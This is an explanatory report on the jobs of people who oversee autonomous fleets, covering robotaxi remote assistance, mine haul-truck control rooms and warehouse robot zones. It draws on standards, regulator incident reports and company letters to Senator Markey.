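# Jobs in the real-time human oversight of autonomous fleets

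## What jobs watch autonomous fleets, and what do they watch?

People oversee driverless taxis, mine haul trucks, warehouse robots and delivery drones as they operate. Some watch the machines move, while others wait until a machine requests help. Others keep pedestrians out of the machines' way or close flooded streets to them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, says the public knew little about this work on robotaxis before 2026. The report draws on letters to the senator from seven companies, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. All seven use such workers but refused to disclose how often the workers step in.

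Before an ordinary robotaxi trip, depot workers charge and clean the car and calibrate its sensors, and a dispatcher confirms that it is ready and puts it into service. The passenger rides with nobody at the wheel. If cones block the drop-off lane near the destination, the car stops and sends its view and a proposed plan to a remote assistance agent, a worker who answers vehicles' requests for help (employers use many titles for this job). The agent approves the plan or suggests another. Motional, a robotaxi company, gives the example of two lane changes in a row to get past the blockage.

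Other people get involved only if the trip does not go smoothly. A passenger who wants help can talk to a worker over the car's audio. If the car stops and cannot continue, a field crew drives out to it. After a collision, a response team deals with the police and the tow truck. If a passenger leaves a door ajar, a gig worker may come to close it. Emergency officials can tell the company to keep its cars out of an area, such as the streets around a fire.

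### Zones, perception and routes

The simplest thing to watch for is a person in the wrong place. A safety zone is a space around autonomous machines, or shared with them, where someone controls whether people and crewed vehicles can be present. Fortune (2019) described Amanda Taillon's job at an Amazon warehouse in Connecticut, where six-foot robot shelves moved behind a chain-link fence. Taillon went in to pick up a fallen toy or clear a robot traffic jam. According to Amazon, a worker doing this job wears a special vest and activates an access path before going in, and robots that come too close stop.

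A perception failure occurs when a machine misses, misclassifies or cannot interpret something around it. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives two examples in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*: a pedestrian the software fails to detect because their clothing is an unusual colour, and freshly poured concrete, which has caused problems for two robotaxi companies. Sometimes the software detects that it cannot interpret an object, and the vehicle stops and requests help. An unreported failure is worse, because the software does not detect a problem and the vehicle neither stops nor requests help. Koopman argues that many robotaxi incidents happen because the vehicle did not detect that it needed help.

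Route risk is danger that comes from where a machine goes, such as a closure, a flood, bad weather, or an emergency scene. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define an "avoidance area" as a place that emergency officials identify in a message to the company. The company must then direct its fleet to leave or stay away for as long as the officials specify.

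The same hazard can fall under more than one heading. A car that drives into wet concrete has had a perception failure, but a dispatcher who knew about the roadworks that morning could have treated them as a route risk and sent the car down another street, which would have been the simpler fix.

### What the machine handles alone

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, is the usual reference for the vocabulary and sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Its international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), reserves "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, at which the system can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" for a sustained period. That task covers steering,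 controlling speed, detecting and responding to what is on the road, and planning manoeuvres, but not strategic choices such as when to make a trip and which destinations and waypoints to use. A system can therefore perform the whole task well and still follow a route that somebody should have changed.

Each system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. For a robotaxi this might be a mapped city district, with limits on time of day or weather. When a vehicle cannot or should not continue, because it has reached the edge of that domain or something has broken, it needs a way to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. A Level 4 system must do this without human help. A Level 3 system may manage it, for instance by pulling onto a shoulder, but cannot guarantee it on a bridge that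 has no shoulder, so it needs a person ready to take over.

Stopping a robotaxi does not remove the risk. Koopman points out that dozens or hundreds of robotaxis waiting for assistance after a power cut or an earthquake could block the roads that emergency crews need.

### Advice or control

The J3016 standard defines two ways for a person to help a vehicle from a distance. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision" of information or advice to a driverless vehicle when its automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the vehicle can continue its trip (quoted in Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*). The system keeps control of the vehicle. In remote driving, the person performs "part or all" of the dynamic driving task in real time, which includes braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear.

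In an interview in SAE International's *SAE revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, used an example to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. A double-parked vehicle blocks a robotaxi's lane, and the only way past crosses a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The robotaxi signals a person in the operations centre. If that person steers it around using a joystick and the car's cameras, they are driving remotely, and the vehicle counts as Level 3. It counts as Level 4 if the person provides remote assistance by sending instructions and the vehicle carries out the pass itself.

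Shi and colleagues propose distinguishing remote driving from remote assistance by what the vehicle does with the human input, whatever equipment the worker uses. They divide driving software into three stages, which are sense (detect and identify what is around), plan (choose an action and a path) and act (work the steering, throttle and brakes). Input counts as assistance if it enters at the sense or plan stage, and as driving if it goes straight to the act stage. A worker could therefore hold a steering wheel and still only be assisting. For example, suppose a car has stopped for a shadow that its software took for an obstacle, and the worker steers straight on. The software treats this input as confirmation that the car can drive over the shadow, then does the driving itself.

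Most of the companies that wrote to Markey limit their staff to assisting the vehicles. Aurora, Motional, Nuro, Zoox and May Mobility all wrote that their staff cannot drive the vehicles, and that the onboard system checks each suggestion before acting on it. Tesla is the exception, because its operators may take direct control as a last resort to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a field crew. They must start at no more than 2 mph and cannot exceed 10 mph.

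The line between remote driving and other remote help is less clear than the companies' letters suggest. Waymo, which runs a large robotaxi service, wrote that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is on the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Under Shi and colleagues' test, this is remote driving if the car treats the prompt as a command to its steering and motor, but not if it treats the prompt as a plan to carry out.

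### Waiting for a request, or looking for trouble

Who has to notice a problem probably matters more for safety than what a worker can do to the vehicle.

In event-driven work, the machine has to detect when it needs help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. They answer a specific request, usually within seconds, and return to a general pool. The company rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight, its weather and its mechanical condition for the whole journey. In continuous monitoring, a person watches the machines and looks for trouble without waiting for a request. The purest example is California's "autonomous vehicle test driver", who sits in the driver's seat of a test car and must be able to take over at once.

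"Monitoring" a fleet can mean watching a queue of help requests or a map of vehicles, which is a different job from watching the road. Tesla and Zoox, another robotaxi company, both describe event-driven help. Tesla's operators monitor a queue of requests, but they cannot connect to a car at will; software assigns them. Zoox wrote that its operations centre monitors the fleet, but that an individual worker is not "in the loop" until a request arrives.

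Watching for problems doesn't make someone a driver either. Shi and colleagues distinguish reactive assistance, which the vehicle requests, from proactive assistance, which begins when a person spots a need, such as a defect that calls for taking the vehicle out of operation. A person could therefore watch a vehicle closely all day without being able to steer it. California's definition of a remote assistant similarly allows the assistant to alert the system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition.

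Event-driven help should sometimes turn into watching. If an agent tells a car that a patch of road is clear, the car may ignore an object it had detected there, and its own collision avoidance becomes less reliable. Shi and colleagues say that when advice takes a vehicle outside its operational design domain like this, the agent must keep monitoring until the manoeuvre is over, but they consider monitoring optional inside the domain.

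Event-driven work lets a small pool of people serve many vehicles. But because the pool responds only to requests, nobody in it sees a failure that goes unreported.

### Koopman's six roles

Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* defines six roles, each of which a person can fill on site or remotely. These replace the choice between "driver" and "assistant", which leaves out much of the work.

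An operator continuously controls at least one part of the driving, such as steering, even if software handles the speed. A supervisor leaves the driving to the machine but watches it and must intervene in time when needed. The supervisor may have a duplicate set of controls or only a stop button.

A decider answers particular questions, such as whether a light is red or green, or whether the car may drive over an object. By the test above, the work is decision if the automation is supposed to notice the problem and ask, and supervision if the person is supposed to notice it. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) recounts a case in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, when a robotaxi's software asked whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. A remote assistant said no, and the robotaxi drove past a stopped bus whose red lights were on. Koopman and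 the industry disagree about how much responsibility comes with such an answer.

Responders take over when an incident has no set procedure, such as a stuck car, a crash or a passenger in difficulty. Mistakes at this point can be the most dangerous. After a collision, someone has to make sure that no one is trapped under the car before it moves, and the car's sensors may be damaged or may never have covered that space.

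Standby staff are on call to fill any of the other roles, so they must be available, sober and alert enough to respond in time. Maintainers charge, clean, repair and calibrate the machines. They may also work remotely, for example by judging whether a car with a malfunction warning can finish its trip.

One worker can fill several roles in a shift, each with different duties. A remote assistance agent waits on standby, acts as a decider for half a minute, and becomes a responder if the car turns out to be stuck. A fleet's SAE level does not determine which roles it needs, and a Level 4 fleet may need all six.

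The scheme has no role for choosing where the fleet goes. A dispatcher who pulls cars off a flooding road does not fit neatly into any of the six. California's rules, however, count dispatching as "remote operations support", alongside remote assistance, remote driving and customer support.

### The jobs side by side

Job titles are a poor guide to what these workers do. Zoox has "TeleGuidance tacticians" and Aurora has "remote assistance specialists", and both mostly answer requests. Amazon lists robotic floor monitors, flow control specialists and reliability maintenance engineers among the jobs its robots have created. The table therefore groups jobs by function. The mine and drone rows describe the usual form of the job, which varies by operator.

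| Function | Job title | What the holder monitors | What the holder can do | Watches or waits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping people and machines apart | Control room operator, mines | Haul trucks and entries to their zone | Direct trucks, manage the zone, stop traffic | Watches continuously |
| Keeping people and machines apart | Robotic floor monitor or similar, Amazon warehouses | Fallen items and robot traffic jams | Open an access path, walk in, clear the floor | Goes in when something falls or jams |
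| Helping a robotaxi | Remote Assistance agent, Waymo | Requests from cars | Answer questions, suggest a path | Waits |
| Helping a robotaxi | TeleGuidance tactician, Zoox | Requests, with a view of what the car senses and intends | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Waits |
| Helping a robotaxi | Remote assistance operator, Tesla | A queue of help requests | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | Waits |
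| Helping a truck | Remote assistance specialist, Aurora | Requests from trucks, such as at an unusual road closure | Give information or advice only | Waits |
| Supervising a vehicle on test | Autonomous vehicle test driver, California DMV | The road and the system, from the driver's seat | Take over at once | Watches continuously |
| Supervising aircraft | Remote pilot, delivery drones | Aircraft, airspace and weather | Hold, divert, recall or land a drone | Watches, often several aircraft at a time |
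| Responding to incidents | Event Response Team member, Waymo | Collisions and other field events | Work with police and riders, arrange towing | Waits |
| Putting vehicles into service | Dispatcher, as in ISO/SAE | Whether each vehicle is ready | Engage the driving system, take the vehicle out of service | Acts at the start and end of service |

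## Who keeps people and machines apart in mines and warehouses?

The first autonomous haul trucks started commercial work in 2008, at mines in Chile and Australia. By 2022 there were about 1,070, two thirds of them in Australia, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*. The study, funded by the US research institute NIOSH, drew on visits to ten mines in four countries. A later estimate, in McNinch's *Machine Situation Awareness (MSA)*, is more than 2,000, or about 3.5% of the world's active haul trucks.

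People still work in pits where the haul trucks have no drivers. They spray the roads from water carts, smooth them with graders, clean up around the excavators with dozers, and drive out to repair broken-down machines. A loaded haul truck weighs hundreds of tonnes and needs a long distance to stop, so mines control who is in the pit and where, and treat the truck's ability to detect people as a backup.

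### How a haulage zone works

To set up the safety zone, staff survey the pit and make a digital map of the roads, intersections, loading areas, dumps and the zone's outer boundary. The trucks steer by this map. Signs, cones and banks of earth mark the boundary on the ground. Western Australia's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), asks mine planners to decide where vehicles enter and leave, how the mine controls those points, and what protects the perimeter.

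The boundaries on an autonomous machine's map have to match those marked on the ground. In May 2018, at a Western Australian pit, somebody entered the wrong boundary for an autonomous drill rig, and the rig drove past a line of cones into an area where people were drilling. Haight and Burgess-Limerick recount that workers saw it coming up behind a crewed drill and called the control room operator, who stopped it about 15 metres short.

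A driver who wants to enter the zone asks the control room for access. The vehicle normally carries equipment that transmits its position and shows the driver where the trucks are. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort vehicle that has it. An escort gives less protection than onboard equipment. At BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, an escort vehicle broke down inside the zone and left the vehicle it was accompanying with fewer safeguards. At another mine, a service vehicle went through without an escort.

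Once a crewed vehicle is inside, the system uses its transmitted position to draw a virtual envelope around it, which miners call a safety bubble or an avoidance boundary. Each truck has its own envelope too. If a crewed vehicle's envelope crosses the lane that a truck is about to use, the truck brakes. It also brakes if its own envelope crosses the edge of its lane, for example when the truck slides on a wet corner.

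The control room operator sends a truck to a destination, and the control system assigns it a lane and clears it to use the road ahead. Displays in crewed vehicles show the cleared stretch as a "permission line", so a driver who looks at the screen can see when an approaching truck is going to turn. Lanes near an excavator change often and can switch from one side of the machine to the other. At Jimblebar, dozer operators who weren't watching their displays found trucks coming into the area they were clearing.

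A truck can stop because another vehicle's envelope is in its lane, its sensors have detected an object, it has lost the network, or a person has ordered it to stop. A truck in "exception" mode holds its brakes until the cause goes away and may then drive off by itself, so nobody should walk up to a truck until someone has suspended it.

To hand an area over to people, somebody locks it in the system so that trucks cannot enter, and the crew goes in to work. Before the trucks come back, staff check that everyone has left, update the map if the ground has changed, and lift the lock. The Department of Mines and Petroleum wants written procedures for checking, clearing and acknowledging each change of mode. These steps depend heavily on memory. At Jimblebar, the drivers of light vehicles did the locking, and trucks drove into areas where a driver had forgotten to lock or had not pressed the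 button properly.

### What ISO 17757 requires

ISO 17757 is the international standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. Its 2019 edition, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick review section by section, requires a way to stop machines remotely and a visible indicator on each machine showing its mode. The machine must stay in a safe state if its position data become too inaccurate, its map no longer matches the terrain, its sensors fall below the minimum standard, or communications fail. If the sensors fall short, the system must also inform the person supervising it.

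The standard requires that no single human error can switch a machine from one mode to another, and that the person who engages autonomous mode can do so from a safe position. Its rules on access are looser. It lists what a mine should consider, such as unauthorised entry and poorly marked areas, and leaves the details to the mine's own risk assessment. The mine also decides how accurate a position or a map has to be.

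Haight and Burgess-Limerick mainly criticise the standard for concentrating on things that break. In several of the incidents below, every component worked as its designers intended, but the people nearby misunderstood what the machine was going to do. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tried four ways of finding such hazards in three one-day workshops, including one on surface haulage. Each workshop had eight or nine people from the industry. They concluded that no single method was enough. The conventional hazard list was easy to use and good for identifying threats, while a newer method based on how people might really respond to a situation scored highest overall. The groups were small, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

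### The people who run the zone

The control room operator assigns trucks to excavators and dumps, grants entry, responds to alarms, talks to people in the pit by radio and can stop the machines. The operator's screens show the trucks and any vehicle that transmits its position, but not whether a road is slippery. Someone in the pit has to report slippery stretches, and the operator then slows the trucks there.

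Two newer jobs support the operator. A "builder" looks after the digital map and takes some radio calls, and an "in-field builder" works on the same task from the pit. Other field staff survey changed ground, escort visitors and restart stopped trucks. They can see the road surface, a fallen rock or a missing sign, but they know only part of what the rest of the fleet is about to do.

The driver of a water cart or light vehicle can see the autonomous trucks through the windscreen and on the display in the cab. Site rules generally require the driver to give way to them. The driver cannot steer a truck, but a truck will stop if it reaches the envelope around the crewed vehicle, and an emergency call can stop all the trucks. In January 2018, a worker saw lightning strike a truck and burst one of its tyres. After the emergency call, every autonomous truck on the site stopped, and staff cleared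 everyone from a 400-metre circle.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In a mine, it is spread across the control room, the pit and the software, so nobody has all of it. People can maintain it only if they keep talking to each other, which is a large part of why the control room is such a hard place to work.

*Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (Chirgwin, 2021) is the longest field study of these rooms. Over six years, Chirgwin observed seven control rooms at four Australian companies, some running crewed fleets and some autonomous ones, and informally interviewed more than 100 people. Chirgwin also worked as a technician on a manufacturer's first Australian deployment, then returned to the same operation six years later and spent five months as a control room operator.

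Chirgwin counted an average of 232 tasks in running a mining fleet. The control room operator had some part in 122 of them and was directly responsible for 52, compared with 17 for the role with the next most. With autonomous trucks, the tasks stayed much the same but became more frequent, coming every few minutes and often several at once. Operators who had expected automation to make the job easier found it harder. They also had to write shift reports manually, although the system already recorded the data.

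Some operators went six hours without a break, even for the toilet, and a few worked the whole shift that way. Often there was nobody to relieve them. Chirgwin saw several fall asleep at their desks. Of 50 operators interviewed, 38 reported health problems, including migraines, lost sleep and diabetes. The study has no comparison group, and Chirgwin does not claim the job caused the illnesses. The missed breaks are better evidence, because Chirgwin watched them happen and found a shortage of relief staff in all seven rooms.

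Other accounts also describe a heavy workload for operators. Pascoe (2020), in *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, interviewed an operator who said that 40 truck drivers could once each think for themselves, whereas one operator now looked after 25 trucks on average, with help from one builder. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched an operator working through a complicated menu to carry out one radio request when a second call came in. The operator was annoyed and had to ask the second caller to repeat the message. The callers in the pit could not tell that the operator was busy.

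Some companies have moved the control room to a city, hundreds of kilometres from the pit. Some operators at one of these centres seemed to get better breaks, but Chirgwin found little other benefit. Crews were still short-handed, and many operators now drove more than half an hour home after a 12-hour shift. The move also takes operators further from the field staff, whose reports they depend on.

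### The truck and the water cart

On the night of August 16, 2014, a control room operator at Jimblebar directed an autonomous truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop to get under an excavator's bucket on the pit floor. The intersection and the loop were in the control system, but no sign or marking on the ground showed that the intersection existed.

A water cart was coming the other way. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the state regulator WorkSafe WA, says the cart's driver did not know the truck's assigned path, recognised it late and tried to get clear. The truck detected the cart in its path, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The collision significantly damaged the truck and caused the driver minor injuries.

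The driver could not tell through the windscreen that trucks turned here. The road appeared to have no junction, and nobody had told the drivers that the new loop was in use. The cab had a display that let the driver follow the truck's path, and the regulator lists as a contributory cause that the driver was "not fully aware" of that path. This seems a little hard on the driver, because a display helps only if the driver is looking at it at the right moment, and a driver has less reason to check it where there appears to be no intersection.

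The regulator put more weight on how the mine had made the change. Somebody had released the loop for use in the control system before anyone marked it out on the ground or told the drivers what it was for, and the procedures for planning and assigning roads did not prevent this. The remedy is to mark the intersection and tell the drivers before releasing it to the trucks. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code, published the next year, lists failure to turn a "virtual intersection" into an actual one among the risks mines should plan for. It also suggests separate roads for light vehicles, which would remove many of the crossings.

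### Other collisions and near misses

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents with automated equipment in the Western Australian regulator's summaries for January 2010 to May 2021. Fifty-three involved haul trucks and eight involved drill rigs. In the most common kind, which accounted for 18 incidents, a crewed vehicle got into a truck's path and made it brake. The vehicles collided in seven of these. The summaries are short and cover only what mines had to report, so they are better evidence of how incidents happen than of how often they happen.

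The display in the cab comes up repeatedly. One light vehicle driver was looking at the screen, which sat between the front seats, while approaching a Y-shaped intersection that did not comply with the site's traffic plan. The truck made an emergency stop about four metres away. The display is safety equipment, but watching it took the driver's attention off the road, so telling drivers to watch it more closely would not have helped.

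Several other cases show different routes to trouble:

| Date | What happened | Cause or likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | A light vehicle and a truck stopped 5–10 metres apart at an intersection | The driver could not find the truck's permission line on the display and was zooming out |
| March 2016 | A water cart and a truck collided on a ramp | The driver saw the truck on the display and judged that there was room; the truck's wheels locked when it braked |
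| January 2018 | A light vehicle drove on through an intersection, less than 10 metres from a turning truck | The driver did not give way, perhaps trusting the truck to stop |
| October 2018 | A worker restarted a stopped truck by hand and drove it into the path of another | The restarted truck was not yet transmitting its position |
| February 2019 | A truck reversed into a parked truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine | A Wi-Fi fault; the company denied that the autonomous system had failed |
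| June 2019 | A water cart stopped three metres from a truck at night | A light tower blocked the driver's view, and the driver misread the display |

The most alarming near miss, in December 2019, involved people on foot. A communications trailer failed, two trucks stopped, and the mine sent two workers to board them and drive them away. Everyone assumed the trucks had lost their connection and could not move. According to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) by DMIRS, the state's mining regulator at the time, the trucks had stayed connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and the system was keeping a safety bubble in place.

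Meanwhile, staff were deactivating those vehicles. When they switched off the last one, the bubble disappeared and both trucks resumed their previous command. Each sounded its horn twice and drove forward. One worker climbed into the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way as the truck went past.

Each truck had lights showing its mode, but neither worker noticed them, and the trucks could not detect that someone was about to climb aboard. DMIRS suggested that earlier communication faults might have made staff less wary. It told mines to define the states in which a person may approach a truck, to make those states recognisable in the field, and to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control. It also called for a risk assessment wherever staff can override a safety function by hand, because switching off a vehicle had removed the only thing keeping the trucks stationary.

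A failure of supervision led to a collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales on May 27, 2019. A trainee under instruction was supervising three semi-autonomous dozers from a remote station while an excavator cleared loose rock behind their working lanes. A site procedure barred crewed machines from active lanes, but no collision avoidance system was operating as a backup. The excavator moved past the end of a protective bank into one of the lanes, and a dozer reversed and hit it.

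The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and hit it several more times, still driving towards its programmed coordinates, until it lost traction and its control system shut it down. This took about 14 seconds. The excavator operator was unhurt. The trainee had been looking for a fault on another dozer, and the station showed the other machines only as small pictures at the side of the screen. The trade publication Mining Monthly reported that the mine then put a proximity warning and automatic stop system on all machinery, gave portable units to staff working in the area, added an aerial camera and moved the machines further apart.

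Wet roads cause a different kind of accident, which a boundary around people does little to prevent. A human driver can see rain and slow down, but the trucks depend on traction control and on someone in the control room to set a lower speed. Ten of the 61 incidents involved a loss of traction. In March 2019 two autonomous trucks slid into each other at Jimblebar after heavy rain, one empty at about 14 km/h and the other loaded at 27 km/h, according to *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*. Nobody was hurt or working close by, but the crash could have been fatal if a light vehicle had been on that stretch.

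Autonomous mines seem to have fewer collisions than the mines they replaced. The rate of haul truck incidents at the Jimblebar mine fell from 590 to 51 per million hours between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, as autonomous trucks came in. The mining company Rio Tinto reported 0.27 collision near misses involving trucks per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its crewed ones. Both sets of figures come from the companies, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are mostly in Australia and may differ from its other sites in more than their trucks. Even so, it would take a lot of other differences to explain a tenfold gap.

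### Fenced robots in warehouses and ports

Warehouse robots are much lighter than haul trucks, but warehouses also keep people out of the area where the machines drive. In Amazon warehouses like Amanda Taillon's, most workers stay outside the fence, at stations where they put goods on the robots' shelves or take them off. Software tracks the robots and plans their routes, but it cannot route them around a person without data showing that the person is there.

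Before going onto the floor, workers originally marked by hand the squares where they would be, and the software sent robots around them. Brad Porter, then a vice-president at Amazon Robotics, told TechCrunch in 2019 that a transmitting vest let robots detect the wearer from further away and change their routes without this step. Workers still activate an access path as well, so one safeguard should still protect them if they misjudge the path or the vest fails.

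The floor monitor's job is therefore much like recovering a stranded truck, since both involve walking in among stopped machines that may start again. The warehouse worker has the advantage of carrying the signal that keeps the machines stopped, whereas the two workers at the Western Australian mine relied on a signal from other vehicles, which somebody else could switch off.

ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers both fenced and shared floors. In a confined zone, fences and controlled gates keep people away from the trucks. Where people share the floor, a truck has to detect a person in its path and stop before it can hurt them. The test for this uses two cylinders, one lying down and about as thick as a body, the other upright and about as thick as a leg. The standard also requires half a metre of clear space beside the truck's route, so a passing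 truck cannot crush someone against a wall or a rack.

Safety inspectors' best-known findings against Amazon have concerned hazards other than robots hitting people. In January 2023 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration cited the company over warehouses in Florida, Illinois and New York where lifting and handling exposed workers to a high risk of back injury. The company settled with the agency over ergonomic hazards in December 2024. A fence can keep a robot from hitting someone, but it doesn't change how much or how fast the person at the station has to lift.

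Automated container ports use fences on a larger scale. Driverless vehicles and stacking cranes work in a closed yard, and a technician who needs to reach a refrigerated container or a broken machine first asks the control room to close off that part of the yard. Separation is harder at the edge, where ordinary lorries come to collect containers. At many terminals the lorry driver has to get out of the cab and stand at a marked point or in a booth before the crane lowers its load.

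### Fixed boundaries or shared space

Separation is strictest underground. Mines commonly keep all other vehicles and pedestrians out of the areas where semi-autonomous loaders work. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from these machines, but they heard of cases in which someone started the equipment in a closed area while people were still at another rock face inside it. Closing an area therefore protects people only if someone reliably checks that everyone has left.

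At the Northparkes mine in New South Wales, closing a section for the loaders also stopped people from passing through it and affected many other tasks. Surface mines have more traffic, so they mostly let people and machines share the space and keep track of everyone in it. Some are going further and running autonomous and crewed trucks on the same roads. One mine that is converting 82 trucks in stages found its haulage routes too complicated for two separate fleets, so its system treats the crewed trucks as if they were autonomous.

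This kind of sharing still depends on transmitters. Sharing space with people who carry none is much harder, because the machine has to detect them itself. Amazon began doing this in 2022 with Proteus, a robot that moves carts among workers without a fence. A slow robot on a flat, well-lit floor can stop within a short distance, so its sensors have a reasonable chance of detecting a person in time.

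A haul truck works in worse conditions and has more mass to stop. ISO 17757 lists dirt on the sensor, poor light, vibration, and small, dark or transparent objects among the causes of perception failure. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard of collisions in which reversing trucks failed to detect an obstacle behind them. Braking for every object would not solve the problem. The trucks at Jimblebar could not distinguish tumbleweed from a vehicle that wasn't transmitting, and some slid out of their lanes when they braked for a suddenly detected object.

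Regulators have not chosen between separating people from autonomous machines and detecting when the two get close. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists both among its five critical controls against collisions with autonomous equipment. The other three are road layout, systems fit for the job, and a reliable way to isolate a machine before anyone touches it. Mines should probably still rely mainly on separation, because a truck that cannot detect a person climbing its ladder is poorly suited to sharing a road with people on foot.

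## What happens when a vehicle asks a person for help?

Robotaxis share the streets with cyclists, roadworks and children because a city, unlike a mine, cannot routinely close a road before people go onto it. Sometimes the automated driving system encounters something it cannot interpret and sends a request to a remote assistance agent. Most of what the public knows about the next few seconds comes from the letters that Aurora and six other companies sent to Senator Markey in February and March 2026.

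### What triggers a request

A vehicle may ask for help even when it is not stuck. Waymo wrote that its cars contact an agent when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the system could confidently carry on. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether anyone is in the car or whether the cabin is clean. In others, the vehicle needs a path around an obstacle. May Mobility's vehicles need an agent's approval for a driving choice that may take them outside their pre-approved behaviour. At Tesla, a passenger can also start a request.

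Motional's cars are usually stopped or moving very slowly while an agent helps them. A Waymo car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an agent, and Waymo says the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. For example, a car might slow down behind a van, send a request, and drive on when the van pulls away.

Waymo considers the raw number of requests a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because it includes requests that nobody needed to answer. That is fair, but the company could have given the number of requests that an agent did answer, and it withheld that too.

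Only Motional said how the subject of its requests has changed. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual static obstacles. By 2026, after the company had improved its cars' ability to change lanes and avoid obstacles, the share was about 6%. Motional has not published the total number of interactions. If the number of other requests had stayed the same, obstacle requests would have fallen by more than 99%, but the share would also have shrunk if other requests had multiplied. The company did not say what the remaining interactions in 2026 were about.

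### How it reaches an agent, and what the agent sees

Software assigns the request. At Waymo, it goes to an available agent certified for that type of request, and each agent's account gives access only to tools they have qualified to use. Tesla's software also picks the operator. Zoox can transfer a session to another centre if the first is too busy or has to evacuate for a fire drill.

The agent then gets a view of the scene. Zoox's tool shows what the car's sensors detect, plays what its microphones pick up, and displays what the car is about to do. Seeing the planned path is especially useful because the agent can spot mistakes in it. Motional's agents see only through the exterior cameras and sensors, and have no access to cameras or sound inside the cabin. Tesla's operators can talk with the passenger.

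The simplest reply is a yes or no to a question about the scene. Sometimes the vehicle sends a plan, which the agent approves or replaces. If the vehicle has no workable plan, the agent can suggest a path. An agent who suggests a path chooses where the car will go, while one who answers a question supplies a fact and the software determines how to use it. A wrong answer can be more dangerous than a bad path, even though the agent decides less.

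### How the vehicle uses the answer

A reply is a few seconds old by the time the vehicle can act on it, so the driving system compares it with what the sensors detect at that moment. In a video that Waymo cites, an agent suggested a route, but the car held back because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did.

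The other companies describe similar checks. A Motional car will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and blocks expired commands. Nuro designs its system to override any input that could create a risk.

Most of the vehicles look for somewhere to stop if they get no answer. An Aurora truck might pull off the freeway. A Waymo car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to stop, and a Motional car moves to a safe position or stays in one. When an agent cannot solve the problem remotely, Motional may send a field crew.

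These arrangements assume that the vehicle can reach a safe place by itself. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objected that a car that needed advice because it could not get past something may also be unable to reach the kerb. Motional's answer is to leave the car where it is, which is reasonable in a drop-off lane but much less so in the fast lane of a motorway.

### What agents may do at each company

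The table compares the seven companies. The delays are one-way transmission times in milliseconds, and some come from later correspondence with Markey's staff.

| Company | What the agent may do | What the vehicle does without an answer or a connection | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path; specially trained agents have a 2 mph tool | Drives on to a place where it can pull over | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
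| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Pulls over | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another, direct it to move or stop at an unusual scene | Moves to or keeps a safe position and stops | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a driving choice | Not disclosed | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway | Not disclosed |
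| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Comes to a safe state | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or destination, nudge the car, lock or unlock doors, reboot systems, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Five of the seven allow only advice. Waymo says its agents only give advice too, but its tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph comes close to remote driving.

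Only members of the Event Response Team, Waymo's most senior agents, may use the tool, which had not been tried on the road as of February 2026. It moves cars slowly, so one that needed 15 metres to clear the lane would take about 17 seconds, with traffic coming up behind. That is still far quicker than waiting for a recovery crew, and the low speed makes a serious mistake by the agent unlikely.

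Tesla goes further and lets an operator drive the car at up to 10 mph if other measures have failed, including "nudges", which are short, slow moves forwards or backwards. The car's own system grants access only after checking the connection quality and the vehicle's condition. Tesla has said both that the car must be moving at no more than 2 mph when the operator takes over and that it must be at a standstill.

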